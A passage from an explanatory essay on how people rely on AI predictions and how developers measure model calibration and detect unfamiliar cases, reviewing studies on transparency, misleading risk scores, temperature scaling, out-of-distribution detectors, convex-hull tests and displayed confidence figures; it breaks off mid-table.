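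The tool may also have drawn attention to the wrong facts. Liu and colleagues asked people which three facts had most influenced their predictions about defendants. In the ICPSR data, people who had experimented with the model named age and type of offence more often than people with fixed explanations did. They named prior convictions less often, although these were among the three facts most strongly related to the outcome. In the COMPAS data, they named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that interactive explanations may reinforce people's biases, but they describe this part of their study as exploratory, and race was one of the stronger predictors in the COMPAS data.

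A slider also doesn't show clearly where the training data end. A user who moves a defendant's age from 40 to 20 gets another prediction in the same form, even though the training data included nobody that young. The slider may accurately show how the model's predictions change with age without providing evidence that they are reliable at 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that future tools could tell users how similar a case is to the training data.

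Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the effects of model transparency using flats in one New York neighbourhood. In their first experiment, people estimated the prices of twelve flats with a model's help. The first ten flats were ordinary, but the last two had unusual combinations of features, such as three bathrooms in 726 square feet (67 square metres). The model was a linear regression, which adds the same amount for a third bathroom whatever the flat's size, and its predictions for the unusual flats were badly wrong.

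Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted price. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. They told some people that it used two of the facts and others that it used all eight. They also showed some people how it calculated the price and hid the calculation from others. Any difference in people's answers therefore had to come from the presentation.

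For each flat, people first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary flats, where doing so would have helped, and on unusual flats they corrected its errors less than people who could not see its workings. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected transparency to help. They repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels, in case New York prices had confused people, and got much the same result.

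In a third experiment, people estimated the price before they saw the model and could then revise their estimate. This time the researchers found no disadvantage from transparency, which led them to two possible explanations for the earlier disadvantage. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, that number was the person's own guess at the model's prediction, and people who understood the model made guesses closer to its mistaken price. The other was information overload. People may not have noticed that the flat was odd because there were so many numbers on the screen.

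The fourth experiment helps separate these explanations. Nobody had to guess the model's prediction, so people who understood the model better no longer started from a different number. Seeing the model's workings still made people worse at correcting its errors on unusual flats. When the researchers added a message saying that a flat was unusual, the difference disappeared. Both results favour overload over anchoring, at least as the explanation for the gap between the two presentations. A reanalysis of the first two experiments also supports overload. The people who saw the workings of the eight-feature model had the most to read, and they were worse than the others at guessing the model's predictions and gave less accurate prices overall.

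The researchers measured success by whether people gave a better price than the model. People could do this from a vague sense that the price looked high, without knowing why a third bathroom had thrown off the formula's estimate. That may be enough for a valuer. The message removed the disadvantage of the transparent model, but not everyone who read it necessarily gave a good price.

### When advice gets worse and nothing looks different

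The odd flats were visibly unusual. But when the relation between inputs and answers changes, as it did for elderly heart patients, each case can look normal while the predictions get worse. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a similar situation, using advice they had written and presented as coming from an AI.

They ran versions of the experiment in a laboratory, with 61 people, and online, with 70. Participants either classified geometric figures by rules they had not been told or decided whether pictures of faces or everyday objects were real or fake. They first did this alone, then sorted the same material in a second session with advice that became much less accurate during the middle phase. The advice was only an answer, with no confidence figure or explanation that might have hinted at the decline. The three best performers could win a bonus, which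 was 40 euros in the laboratory, so people had some reason to care about wrong advice.

After the decline, people said they trusted the advice more and distrusted it less. Peters and Scharlau had expected them to notice the decline and report the opposite.

Some participants were told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. They performed worse than people with neutral instructions, and their reported trust and distrust changed in the same way. A likely reason is that the instruction applied equally to good and bad advice, like the general warning in the example of the 40 yes-or-no questions. Peters and Scharlau connect their result to the disclaimers that chatbots display before a conversation, which are also general warnings to be careful, with no indication of where care is needed.

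In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments, people responded to a model's poor score when the researchers showed it to them. Noticing a decline in performance from individual answers is much harder, particularly when people aren't sure of the right answer themselves.

### Whether expertise protects

Most of these participants were judging things they knew little about, such as whether a stranger would miss a court date. Professionals might do better, since they can compare the advice with their own experience.

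Morey, Rayo and Woods tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the method. Each participant reviewed ten patients and rated, from 0 to 10, how concerned they were that the patient would need emergency care. They always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and personal details. Depending on the condition, they also saw a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who had an emergency and low ratings to those who did not.

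*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53–67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones.

A fall can exceed 100% because the figures measure how well participants separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI they give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A fall of 100% would close it, and a fall of 120% would reverse it, with emergencies rated 0.6 points lower than other patients. Participants given the most misleading predictions did mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

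Participants had the knowledge to do better, as some of the patients whom the algorithm misjudged were easy for those working without it. The data needed for a sound judgment were on the screen in every condition, but a misleading prediction was enough to overturn that judgment. On their own, the highlighted notes had a weaker effect in the same direction as the predictions, and adding them to a prediction made no significant difference. Rayo said that the risk indicator, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Even notes on data that contradicted a wrong prediction had little influence, according to Ohio State University.

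Further analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants could not reliably recognise when a prediction was right, and that the prediction changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers therefore do not attribute the fall in performance to laziness. Suresh and colleagues saw a similar fall among ordinary adults, who could usually tell which of two crowds was larger but did worse when shown a model's incorrect answer.

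The study is better evidence about knowledge than about long experience. Only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed, and most of the students were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training. The researchers accounted for differences in clinical experience, and they state more generally in AI Frontiers that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Still, a dozen licensed nurses are too few to show how a nurse with twenty years' experience would respond. The researchers also sorted cases by how misleading the prediction was, and a prediction can be misleading even when the patient closely resembles those in the training data. The study does offer a warning about the remedy, because being able to judge a case unaided does not ensure that a person will still do so once a prediction is on the screen.

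Expertise can still help some people. It seems to have helped the minority of bail judges who improved on the algorithm by using information it lacked. A nurse who hears a patient struggling for breath also has such information, but the participants in the nursing study saw only data on a screen, much of which an algorithm could use too.

### When people notice

People can notice that a case is unusual only if it is unusual by their own standards. Most people would find three bathrooms in 67 square metres odd, but they would see nothing odd about a 22-year-old defendant unless they knew that the model had learned only from people aged 25 and over. Likewise, a 250-character biography looks like any other short biography to a reader who doesn't know the training data. A designer who expects users to catch unfamiliar cases therefore has to consider whether those cases look strange to someone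 who knows the subject but not the data.

People can easily miss a visible oddity when the screen is full. They were misled more by the same flats when they could see the model's workings, but a short message about the flat removed the difference. This suggests that some people who miss an unusual case could have recognised it if something had drawn their attention to it.

People who notice that a case is unusual and reject the model's prediction also need another way to judge the case. People judging young defendants were right about 55% of the time without help, so rejecting the model's answer would have gained them little even if they had known that the model was unreliable. The nursing students had much better judgment of their own but did not use it once they saw a prediction. It may matter whether people form their own view before or after seeing the model. In the flat experiments,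 transparency did no detectable harm when people had committed to a price before seeing the model, though that experiment also differed from the others in other ways.

When each case looks ordinary and only the outcomes have changed, users have little chance of spotting a bad prediction, even if they are observant and know the subject. The clerk handling the 250-square-metre flat has a better chance because the size is on the form. A clerk who knows that large flats nearby sell for about 700,000 euros has good reason to question a valuation of 1,050,000 euros. A clerk who is new to the area can see that the flat is unusually large, but has no better figure to offer the owner.

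## Checking whether the model's confidence holds for unfamiliar cases

A clerk who is new to the area could send the 250-square-metre flat to a valuer if the model's confidence were low. But models usually calculate confidence without comparing the case with the training data. Developers therefore need to test whether confidence falls when accuracy does, and often need separate software to detect unfamiliar cases.

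### From class scores to a confidence figure

Suppose a model sorts photographs of skin marks into moles, warts and melanomas. For each photograph it calculates a score for every class, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a class = exp(its score) / (sum of exp(score) over all classes)

| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Probability if all scores are halved |
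|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 3.0 | 20.09 | 76.6% | 56.9% |
| Wart | 1.5 | 4.48 | 17.1% | 26.9% |
| Melanoma | 0.5 | 1.65 | 6.3% | 16.3% |

The model's answer is "mole", with a confidence of 76.6%.

Language models use softmax to give a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the answer's letter can serve as the model's confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) notes that this probability is often well calibrated, but doesn't directly measure uncertainty about the meaning of a longer answer. Developers can also have the model state its confidence as a number. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses softmax to give a probability to each number from 0 to 100.

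Training tends to make models overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trace this to the penalty that training reduces, minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, training can reduce the penalty further by pushing those probabilities closer to 100%. In one network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, confidence and accuracy differed by 16.5 percentage points on average.

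Temperature scaling cut that gap to 1.3 points. This method divides every score by the same number, the temperature, before applying softmax. The last column of the table shows the effect of a temperature of 2. Developers choose the temperature that gives the smallest penalty on held-out cases. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues assumed that the training data, the held-out cases and later cases came from the same distribution. A single temperature also applies to every case, so it can correct confidence that is too high for all of them, but not confidence that is about right for ordinary flats and far too high for large ones.

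### High confidence in things the model has never seen

If someone uploads a photograph of a coffee stain, the skin model still gives probabilities for mole, wart and melanoma that add up to 100%. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the closed-world assumption that the training data include every class the model will be used on.

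Softmax also discards a possible warning sign, low scores for every class, because only the differences between scores affect the result. Scores of −7, −8.5 and −9.5 give the same 76.6% as scores of 3, 1.5 and 0.5. A coffee stain could therefore match all three classes badly and still get a confident answer of "mole" because the other two matched even worse.

Confidence can rise as a case moves away from the training data. Suppose the agency has a second model, which predicts whether a flat will sell slowly or quickly, and its score for "slowly" exceeds its score for "quickly" by 0.05 × (area − 70). The model predicts a slow sale with 82% confidence for a flat of 100 square metres, and with 99.99% confidence for one of 250 square metres, which is far outside the records. A temperature of 2 lowers the second figure only to 98.9%, and at 450 square metres the confidence is again 99.99%, even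 with that temperature.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the same thing happens in ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. These networks are made up of linear pieces, and far enough from the training data, in almost any direction, only one piece applies. As inputs move farther out, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, so confidence approaches 100%. Dividing the scores by a fixed temperature doesn't prevent this.

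The proof does not apply directly to photographs, because pixels have a limited range of values, so Hein and colleagues also ran experiments. One network had learned to recognise ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs from these classes and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of them. This drop was too small to separate the two groups. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

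Hein and colleagues then trained the network to give low confidence to images of random noise. This reduced its average confidence on house numbers to 26%, but the average stayed at 76% on photographs of other kinds of objects that otherwise closely resembled the training data. Another remedy is to add a class for "none of these". *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this stops confidence from becoming arbitrarily high far from the data. Neither remedy necessarily helps with a large flat, which resembles an ordinary flat much more than it resembles noise.

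### Calibration error by group

Developers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort test cases into bins by confidence, such as 80–90%. For each bin they take the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. They then average these differences, giving bins with more cases more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

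In a simplified, hypothetical test of 1,000 cases, the model gives 90% confidence to every familiar case and 88% to every unfamiliar one, so all of them fall into the same confidence bin.

| Cases | Number | Average confidence | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 90% | 819 (91%) | 1 point too low |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 88% | 60 (60%) | 28 points too high |
| All | 1,000 | 89.8% | 879 (87.9%) | 1.9 points too high |

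The expected calibration error (ECE) is 1.9 points, which looks excellent, but confidence is 28 points too high on the unfamiliar cases. That gap nearly disappears in the overall average because unfamiliar cases make up only a tenth of the test and confidence is slightly too low on the familiar ones. Temperature scaling would not help much. Lowering every confidence score by about 2 points would close the overall gap, but confidence would still be about 26 points too high on the unfamiliar cases.

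Developers therefore need to check calibration separately for each group of cases that might differ from the rest, such as different hospitals, age bands, types of scanner or sizes of flat. Developers could also group cases by year, since the heart surgery formula described earlier became less accurate over time.

Each group needs enough cases with known answers. With 100 unfamiliar cases, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. That is enough to show that 88% confidence is too high, but not to reliably detect a gap of 5 points. Small groups also make the ECE less dependable. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, point out that it is sensitive to small test sets and depends on the choice of bins.

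A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still not be useful. If it gave every patient the average risk, it would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A buyer could also ask for the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and both poor calibration and a failure to separate cases raise the score.

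### Results from 2019 to 2026

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) carried out the first large comparison of confidence methods on shifted data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of strength, and ran similar tests on text and online advertising data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the shift increased. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data and small shifts but much less well on large ones. On the advertising data, it gave worse probabilities than no correction.

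The best method overall was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar for familiar cases but vary more for unfamiliar ones, which makes the average less extreme there. Using five networks was enough to get most of the benefit.

Artificial distortions may not represent the changes that occur in real use. Roschewitz and colleagues tested 420 models on eight image tasks with real changes, including different scanners, patient populations, countries and tissue-staining methods. Networks adapted from foundation models, which developers train on very large general datasets, were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Ensembles again helped, and ensembles of networks adapted from foundation models gave the best results.

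For a single network, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images, such as pictures of textures, to the held-out data used for correcting confidence. For ensembles, this step worsened the balance between calibration on familiar and shifted images. Recent methods designed for shifted data were not necessarily much better than simple ones. Improving calibration on shifted images often made it worse on familiar ones, so a developer needs to know roughly how many unfamiliar cases to expect.

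Outsiders rarely know exactly what a language model's training data contain, so studies often define unfamiliar cases as ones unlike the data used to adjust the model's confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) used mathematics problems to train models to give their confidence before and after reasoning, then tested them on science and trivia questions. On two of the three test sets, its method had a lower calibration error than the best competing method that gave only one confidence figure. Some miscalibration remained, and the paper describes calibration on unfamiliar tasks as challenging.

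*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested calibration across languages as well as subjects. When the test languages differed from those used for calibration, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 14 points for token probabilities and 8 for the paper's main method. Another version of the method was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed. The method's mathematical guarantee no longer holds when the test data differ from the calibration data, a limitation it shares with basic prediction sets.

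Further training can also affect a model's confidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that training on human ratings of answers may make a language model's token probabilities less well calibrated, and that the confidence the model states in words or numbers can be more reliable than those probabilities. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling only partly corrected the overconfidence of models tuned on human preferences when the test data had shifted.

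*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions, where they got 58.6% right, but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

In one test, the models predicted a person's age at death from the person's sex and a minimum age, and gave the probability that the prediction was within a given margin. The true probability came from US life tables. When the margin was one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

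Models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 3.7 points across the whole life-expectancy test, compared with 15 for the other models. Their overconfidence also grew less with difficulty, by about 1.7 points for every 10-point fall in the highest achievable accuracy, compared with 7.3 points for the others.

A question can be hard without being unfamiliar. For example, nobody can predict a stranger's age at death to within a year. With both hard and unfamiliar questions, a model's accuracy can drop further than its confidence. The large difference between the two types of model is also a reason to test the exact model people will use, instead of relying on results for language models in general.

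### Distances, neighbours and confidence thresholds

A clerk can allow for a model's overconfidence on unfamiliar cases only if someone can tell which cases are unfamiliar. A detector calculates a score for each case and flags the case if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest detector uses the model's own confidence as the score and flags cases where it is low. It needs no access to the training data, but it misses any unfamiliar case that gets high confidence, as most of the house numbers did.

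Other detectors measure how far a case is from the training examples. A good measure, such as the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how inputs vary together. The flat of 45 square metres with four bedrooms, for example, is far from the usual pattern of larger flats having more bedrooms. Comparing individual pixels would be of little use for photographs, so detectors use features, the numbers that a network calculates from an image and then uses to produce its class scores. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that measures the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to those typical of each class.

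A class may not have one typical form. For example, cats photographed indoors and outdoors could form two clusters of features, with few images near the average of the two. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids relying on an average by measuring the distance to, say, the fifth-closest training example. Software can also check whether the neighbours have the label the model predicts. If the skin model predicts "mole" but four of the five most similar training photographs show melanomas, a doctor should look again, even if the model is confident and the photograph is of a familiar kind.

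Software can use these distances to lower the model's confidence in a case instead of flagging it. Roschewitz and colleagues included a method that gives each case its own temperature based on its distance from its neighbours at several stages of the network. This removes one weakness of ordinary temperature scaling, but the newer methods, including this one, did not necessarily improve much on simple ones as a group.

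A detector's published success rate may not apply to a buyer's own cases. Zhu and colleagues criticise the usual test, which measures how well a detector separates images of known classes from images of new classes. The test leaves out changed images of known classes, such as blurred photographs or cartoons of cats, which can also cause errors. It also counts accepting an image as a success even if the model then misclassifies it.

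Zhu and colleagues instead tested whether detectors rejected the images that the model got wrong and kept those it got right. Across 45 image classifiers and eight test sets, the simple confidence threshold did about as well as newer methods, and sometimes better. Some detectors almost failed with one classifier but were the best for another. A buyer should therefore ask for the detector to be tested with the model it will monitor, using the kinds of change likely in practice.

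### The convex-hull test

The clerk checked whether 250 lies between 40 and 100. For any number of inputs, the exact equivalent is to check whether a new case lies inside the convex hull of the training cases, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For two inputs, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the training cases, plotted as points. A new case is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training cases, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1.

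Suppose the agency's five flats, from smallest to largest, have one, two, two, three and four bedrooms. The new flat has 45 square metres and four bedrooms, both within the ranges in the records. But a weighted average of the five flats has four bedrooms only if all the weight is on the 100-square-metre flat, so no weighted average gives 45 square metres with four bedrooms, and the new flat is outside the hull.

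*To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) proposes testing whether each case a model handles lies inside the convex hull of its training data. If a case is outside, software finds the nearest point in the hull and reports how far away it is and which inputs differ. Yousefzadeh and Cao applied the test to three datasets, holding back some records from each as test cases.

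| Records | Test cases outside the hull |
|---|---|
| US census data, for predicting income | 52% |
| FICO credit data, for predicting financial risk | 54% |
| Over a million records of US veterans with HIV | 15% |

One of the veterans had an estimated kidney filtration rate of 5, and anything under 60 indicates kidney disease. The nearest point in the hull of the training data had a healthy rate of 88. A doctor who saw both figures would have good reason to doubt the model's prediction for this veteran.

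The reported distance needs more careful interpretation because it can change with the inputs' units. For this veteran it was 189, which matches a calculation using the original units. A difference of 123 in platelet count therefore contributed far more than a rise in creatinine, another measure of kidney function, from 1.1 to 10.9. Changing the units could also change the nearest point, but not whether the veteran was inside the hull.

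Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, object that with more than about 100 inputs, almost every new case is outside the hull. The outer tenth of the radius contains 19% of a circle's area, but more than 99.99% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume, so nearly every point in the ball is close to the edge, where it is hard to surround with other points. If the data are spread evenly through such a ball, it takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d training cases for the hull to contain most new ones, where d is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs, that is about 11 trillion training cases.

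Real images gave similar results. Balestriero and colleagues took features from an image-recognition network and measured what share of test images were inside the hull of about a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. They conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate poor performance, since such networks recognise new images very well.

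Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?*, reply that many applications use only 10 to 50 inputs, and that extrapolation can matter even if it is common. Their veterans' data support the first point. With 23 inputs, 85% of the test cases were inside the hull, far more than for images with 20 features and a similar number of training cases. The number of inputs is therefore not enough to predict whether the test will be informative.

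Yousefzadeh and Cao also accept that extrapolation can lead to good decisions and that no rule identifies the bad ones. They want models to report when and how they extrapolate so that experts can judge the decisions. They proposed adding this requirement to the EU's AI Act, which was then a draft.

The objection is convincing for images and text, where a yes-or-no hull test would flag nearly every case. The test is more useful for tables with a few dozen inputs, but if it flagged half of all credit applicants, a loan officer would still learn very little from a flag. Distance from the hull is more informative, because a case just outside may be almost as predictable as one inside. To check this, developers can group test cases by distance and compare accuracy and confidence in each group. If accuracy drops sharply beyond some distance, that distance is a sensible threshold for the flag,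 which has little value if there is no such drop.

### What these methods miss

Each detector compares a case with the training data in only one way, so it can pass a case that another would catch.

| Method | Flags a case if | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The model's confidence is low | Unfamiliar cases with high confidence |
| Distance to class centres | Its features are far from every class average | Cases in an empty area between clusters |
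| Nearest neighbours | Its features are far from the closest training examples | Differences that the features do not capture |
| Convex hull | No weighted average of training cases matches it | Gaps inside the hull |

The last weakness, gaps in the data inside the hull, is easy to overlook. If the agency had sold only flats of 40 to 50 and 90 to 100 square metres, a flat of 70 would be inside the hull, though the records contain no flats of similar size. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on exposure to several pesticides at once, notes that areas inside the hull may contain little or no data. A nearest-neighbour detector could find such a gap.

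No detector can use information that the records leave out. If the agency never recorded damp, none of the four methods can distinguish a flat with serious damp from an otherwise identical dry one.

Most importantly, none of the four tests detects a change in how inputs relate to correct answers, so all four could have missed the elderly heart patients whose risk the formula overstated. To find such a change, developers have to compare the model's predictions with recent outcomes, period by period.

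For the agency, that means comparing valuations with actual sale prices every few months. If prices across the city fell by a fifth, the flat of 250 square metres would still set off a flag, but a flat of 70 square metres valued at 330,000 euros would not, even though its valuation would be about 66,000 euros too high.

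## Deciding whether to show a confidence figure

Once developers have tested a model's confidence figures, they have to decide whether to show them to users. An accurate figure can help a loan officer or a clerk see which predictions to doubt, but their decisions may not improve, because that also depends on what else they know and how they respond to the figure. An inaccurate figure can leave them worse off than having no figure.

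### A lending decision

Suppose a lender gains 1 (in thousands of euros, say) on each loan that the borrower repays and loses 4 on each default. If the chance of repayment is p, the average result of lending is

1 × p − 4 × (1 − p) = 5p − 4

This is zero at p = 80%, so the lender should approve applicants above 80% and decline those below. At 90%, a loan is worth +0.5 on average. If the model shows 90% for an applicant whose true chance is 70%, the loan is worth −0.5, and the lender would do better to decline.

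Accurate confidence figures help a lender tell good loans from bad ones. Suppose the lender earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default. Half the applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, and the other half have a 70% chance. If the lender can't tell them apart, it breaks even by approving everyone. With accurate figures, it approves only the first half and earns an average of 0.25 units per applicant. If the model shows 90% for everyone, the lender approves everyone and breaks even, but expects to earn 0.5 units per loan.

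A confidence figure is useful only if it can change a decision, so a designer should first work out which decisions it could change. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80%. If every applicant's chance were between 85% and 95%, the lender would approve them all with or without the figures. Software could also apply the 80% rule without showing anyone the figure. The main reason to show it to a loan officer is that the officer may know something that isn't in the model's data, such as that the applicant has just lost a job.

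### Better-placed trust, similar decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether confidence figures help people decide when to use a model's answer. Each of the 72 participants predicted whether 40 people earned more than $50,000 a year, with the cases spread over five bands of model confidence. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. Four of the eight experimental conditions included the confidence figure.

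People who saw the figure switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Their trust therefore followed the model's reliability more closely, but their final answers were not clearly more accurate. With only about nine people per condition, the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gap by noting that people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same cases. A low confidence figure gives people good reason to doubt the model, but keeping their own answer helps little if the case is hard for them too. A high figure often comes with an easy case, on which they may already agree with the model.

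Confidence figures improved accuracy in an experiment on identifying plants and animals. Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, 2023) showed 201 people photographs with six possible names, ranked by an image-recognition model. About half the participants also saw a probability and a coloured bar for each name. Those participants chose the right name 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranking. But they would have been right 59% of the time if they had always chosen the first name on the list.

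People can also ignore confidence figures almost entirely. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams. Each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. Across 1,440 decisions, the teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the AI answers and 81.7% afterwards, but the confidence figures did not strongly predict whether a team switched.

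One of the researchers went through recordings of the matches and noted what teams relied on when they revised an answer. Teams relied on agreement between AI agents in 54.8% of these decisions, on the players' own knowledge in 35%, and on the confidence figures in only 2.2%. Decisions based on the confidence figures were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for those based on the players' own knowledge.

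The players had good reason to pay little attention to the confidence figures. Different developers had built the 16 agents, so the same percentage could mean different things for different agents. On one question, an agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. The agents also ran on older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and better-calibrated figures might be more useful. The study was observational, so the figures may also have influenced players who never mentioned them.

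### When the model is less accurate than its user

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) examined whether the benefit of showing confidence depends on how good the model is. They had 135 people sort 192 photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and trucks. Noise made most of the photographs hard to recognise. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from one of three classifiers, could change their answer and then learned the right one. Some saw only the classifier's top answer. Others saw all 16 categories shaded green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

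All three classifiers started from the same network, which was trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers then trained two of them further on noisy photographs. The table compares people who saw the shading with people who saw only the top answer.

| Further training on noisy photographs | Classifier's accuracy | Odds of a correct final answer | Odds of switching after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
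| None | Well below people's | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| Brief | About the same as people's | No clear difference | 41% higher |
| Longer | Above people's | 14% higher | 30% lower |

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If people would be right 80% of the time without the shading, these changes in the odds would lower that to 75.5% with the weakest classifier and raise it to 82% with the strongest.

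Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that calibration explains much of this pattern, since the least accurate classifier also had the highest calibration error. The experiment can't separate the effects of poor calibration and low accuracy. The shading also showed people several possible answers instead of one, which may have made them more willing to switch.

These results matter for unfamiliar cases because the weakest classifier was never trained on noisy photographs. Its accuracy and calibration were poor, as often happens when a case differs from the training data. Showing its confidence made people switch answers more often and answer less accurately, even though they saw the right answer after every photograph.

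A model's confidence figures may be accurate for familiar cases but not for unfamiliar ones. Suppose a lender's model gives some applicants a 90% chance of repaying. In tests, 90% of the salaried applicants with that figure repay, but only 70% of the newly self-employed ones do. The lender has good reason to show the figure for salaried applicants and to withhold it for newly self-employed applicants until developers have corrected it.

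### The effect of confident errors on later decisions

A few misleading figures can also make people worse at using accurate ones. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment and then learned the result. The researchers had made up the questions, so participants had to rely on the confidence figures instead of their own knowledge.

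For one group, the AI's confidence was generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones throughout. A second group had ten questions like this, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more questions like the first ten. The second group bet less on average (5 cents compared with 7) and judged fewer answers correctly (78% compared with 89%). After the five errors, it earned 4.0 cents per question, while the first group earned 5.2 cents over the same stretch.

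Underconfidence also reduced people's earnings, which fell to 4.2 cents per question after the AI gave five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40%. But their bets fell less than after confident errors.

The damage depended on the number of errors. A single confident error did not clearly reduce people's bets. After nine confident errors, participants earned 2.9 cents per question, compared with 5.3 cents for people who saw none. When the game mixed mathematics and trivia questions but confident errors occurred in only one subject, bets fell by about 0.9 cents in that subject and 0.5 cents in the other.

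Participants could bet that an answer was right or that it was wrong, so smaller bets show that they had become less sure how to interpret the confidence figures, not just that they expected more errors. In the lending example, a run of defaults among self-employed applicants with figures of 90% could make officers disregard accurate figures for salaried applicants. But the participants learned of each error at once, while officers might not hear of a default for years and could approve many more bad loans before their trust fell.

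### Showing more confidence than the model has

If people give good advice too little weight, a designer could try to compensate by displaying more confidence than the model has. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks: identifying a painting's period, recognising a US city from a photograph, spotting sarcasm and estimating income from census data. The study used the average answer of earlier participants in place of an AI model's advice, and the confidence of that advice was roughly calibrated.

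The researchers first recorded how people responded to this advice. They then trained small neural networks to predict whether a person would revise an answer, which happened about half the time, and by how much. Using these predictions, they looked for the change in displayed confidence that should lead to the best final answers. Their formula can be written in terms of odds:

shown odds = e^β × (original odds)^α

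Here e is about 2.718, and α and β are numbers that the optimisation selects. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the figure unchanged. For illustration, the table uses α = 1 and β = 1.

| Original confidence | Shown confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 73% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 86% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 96% |

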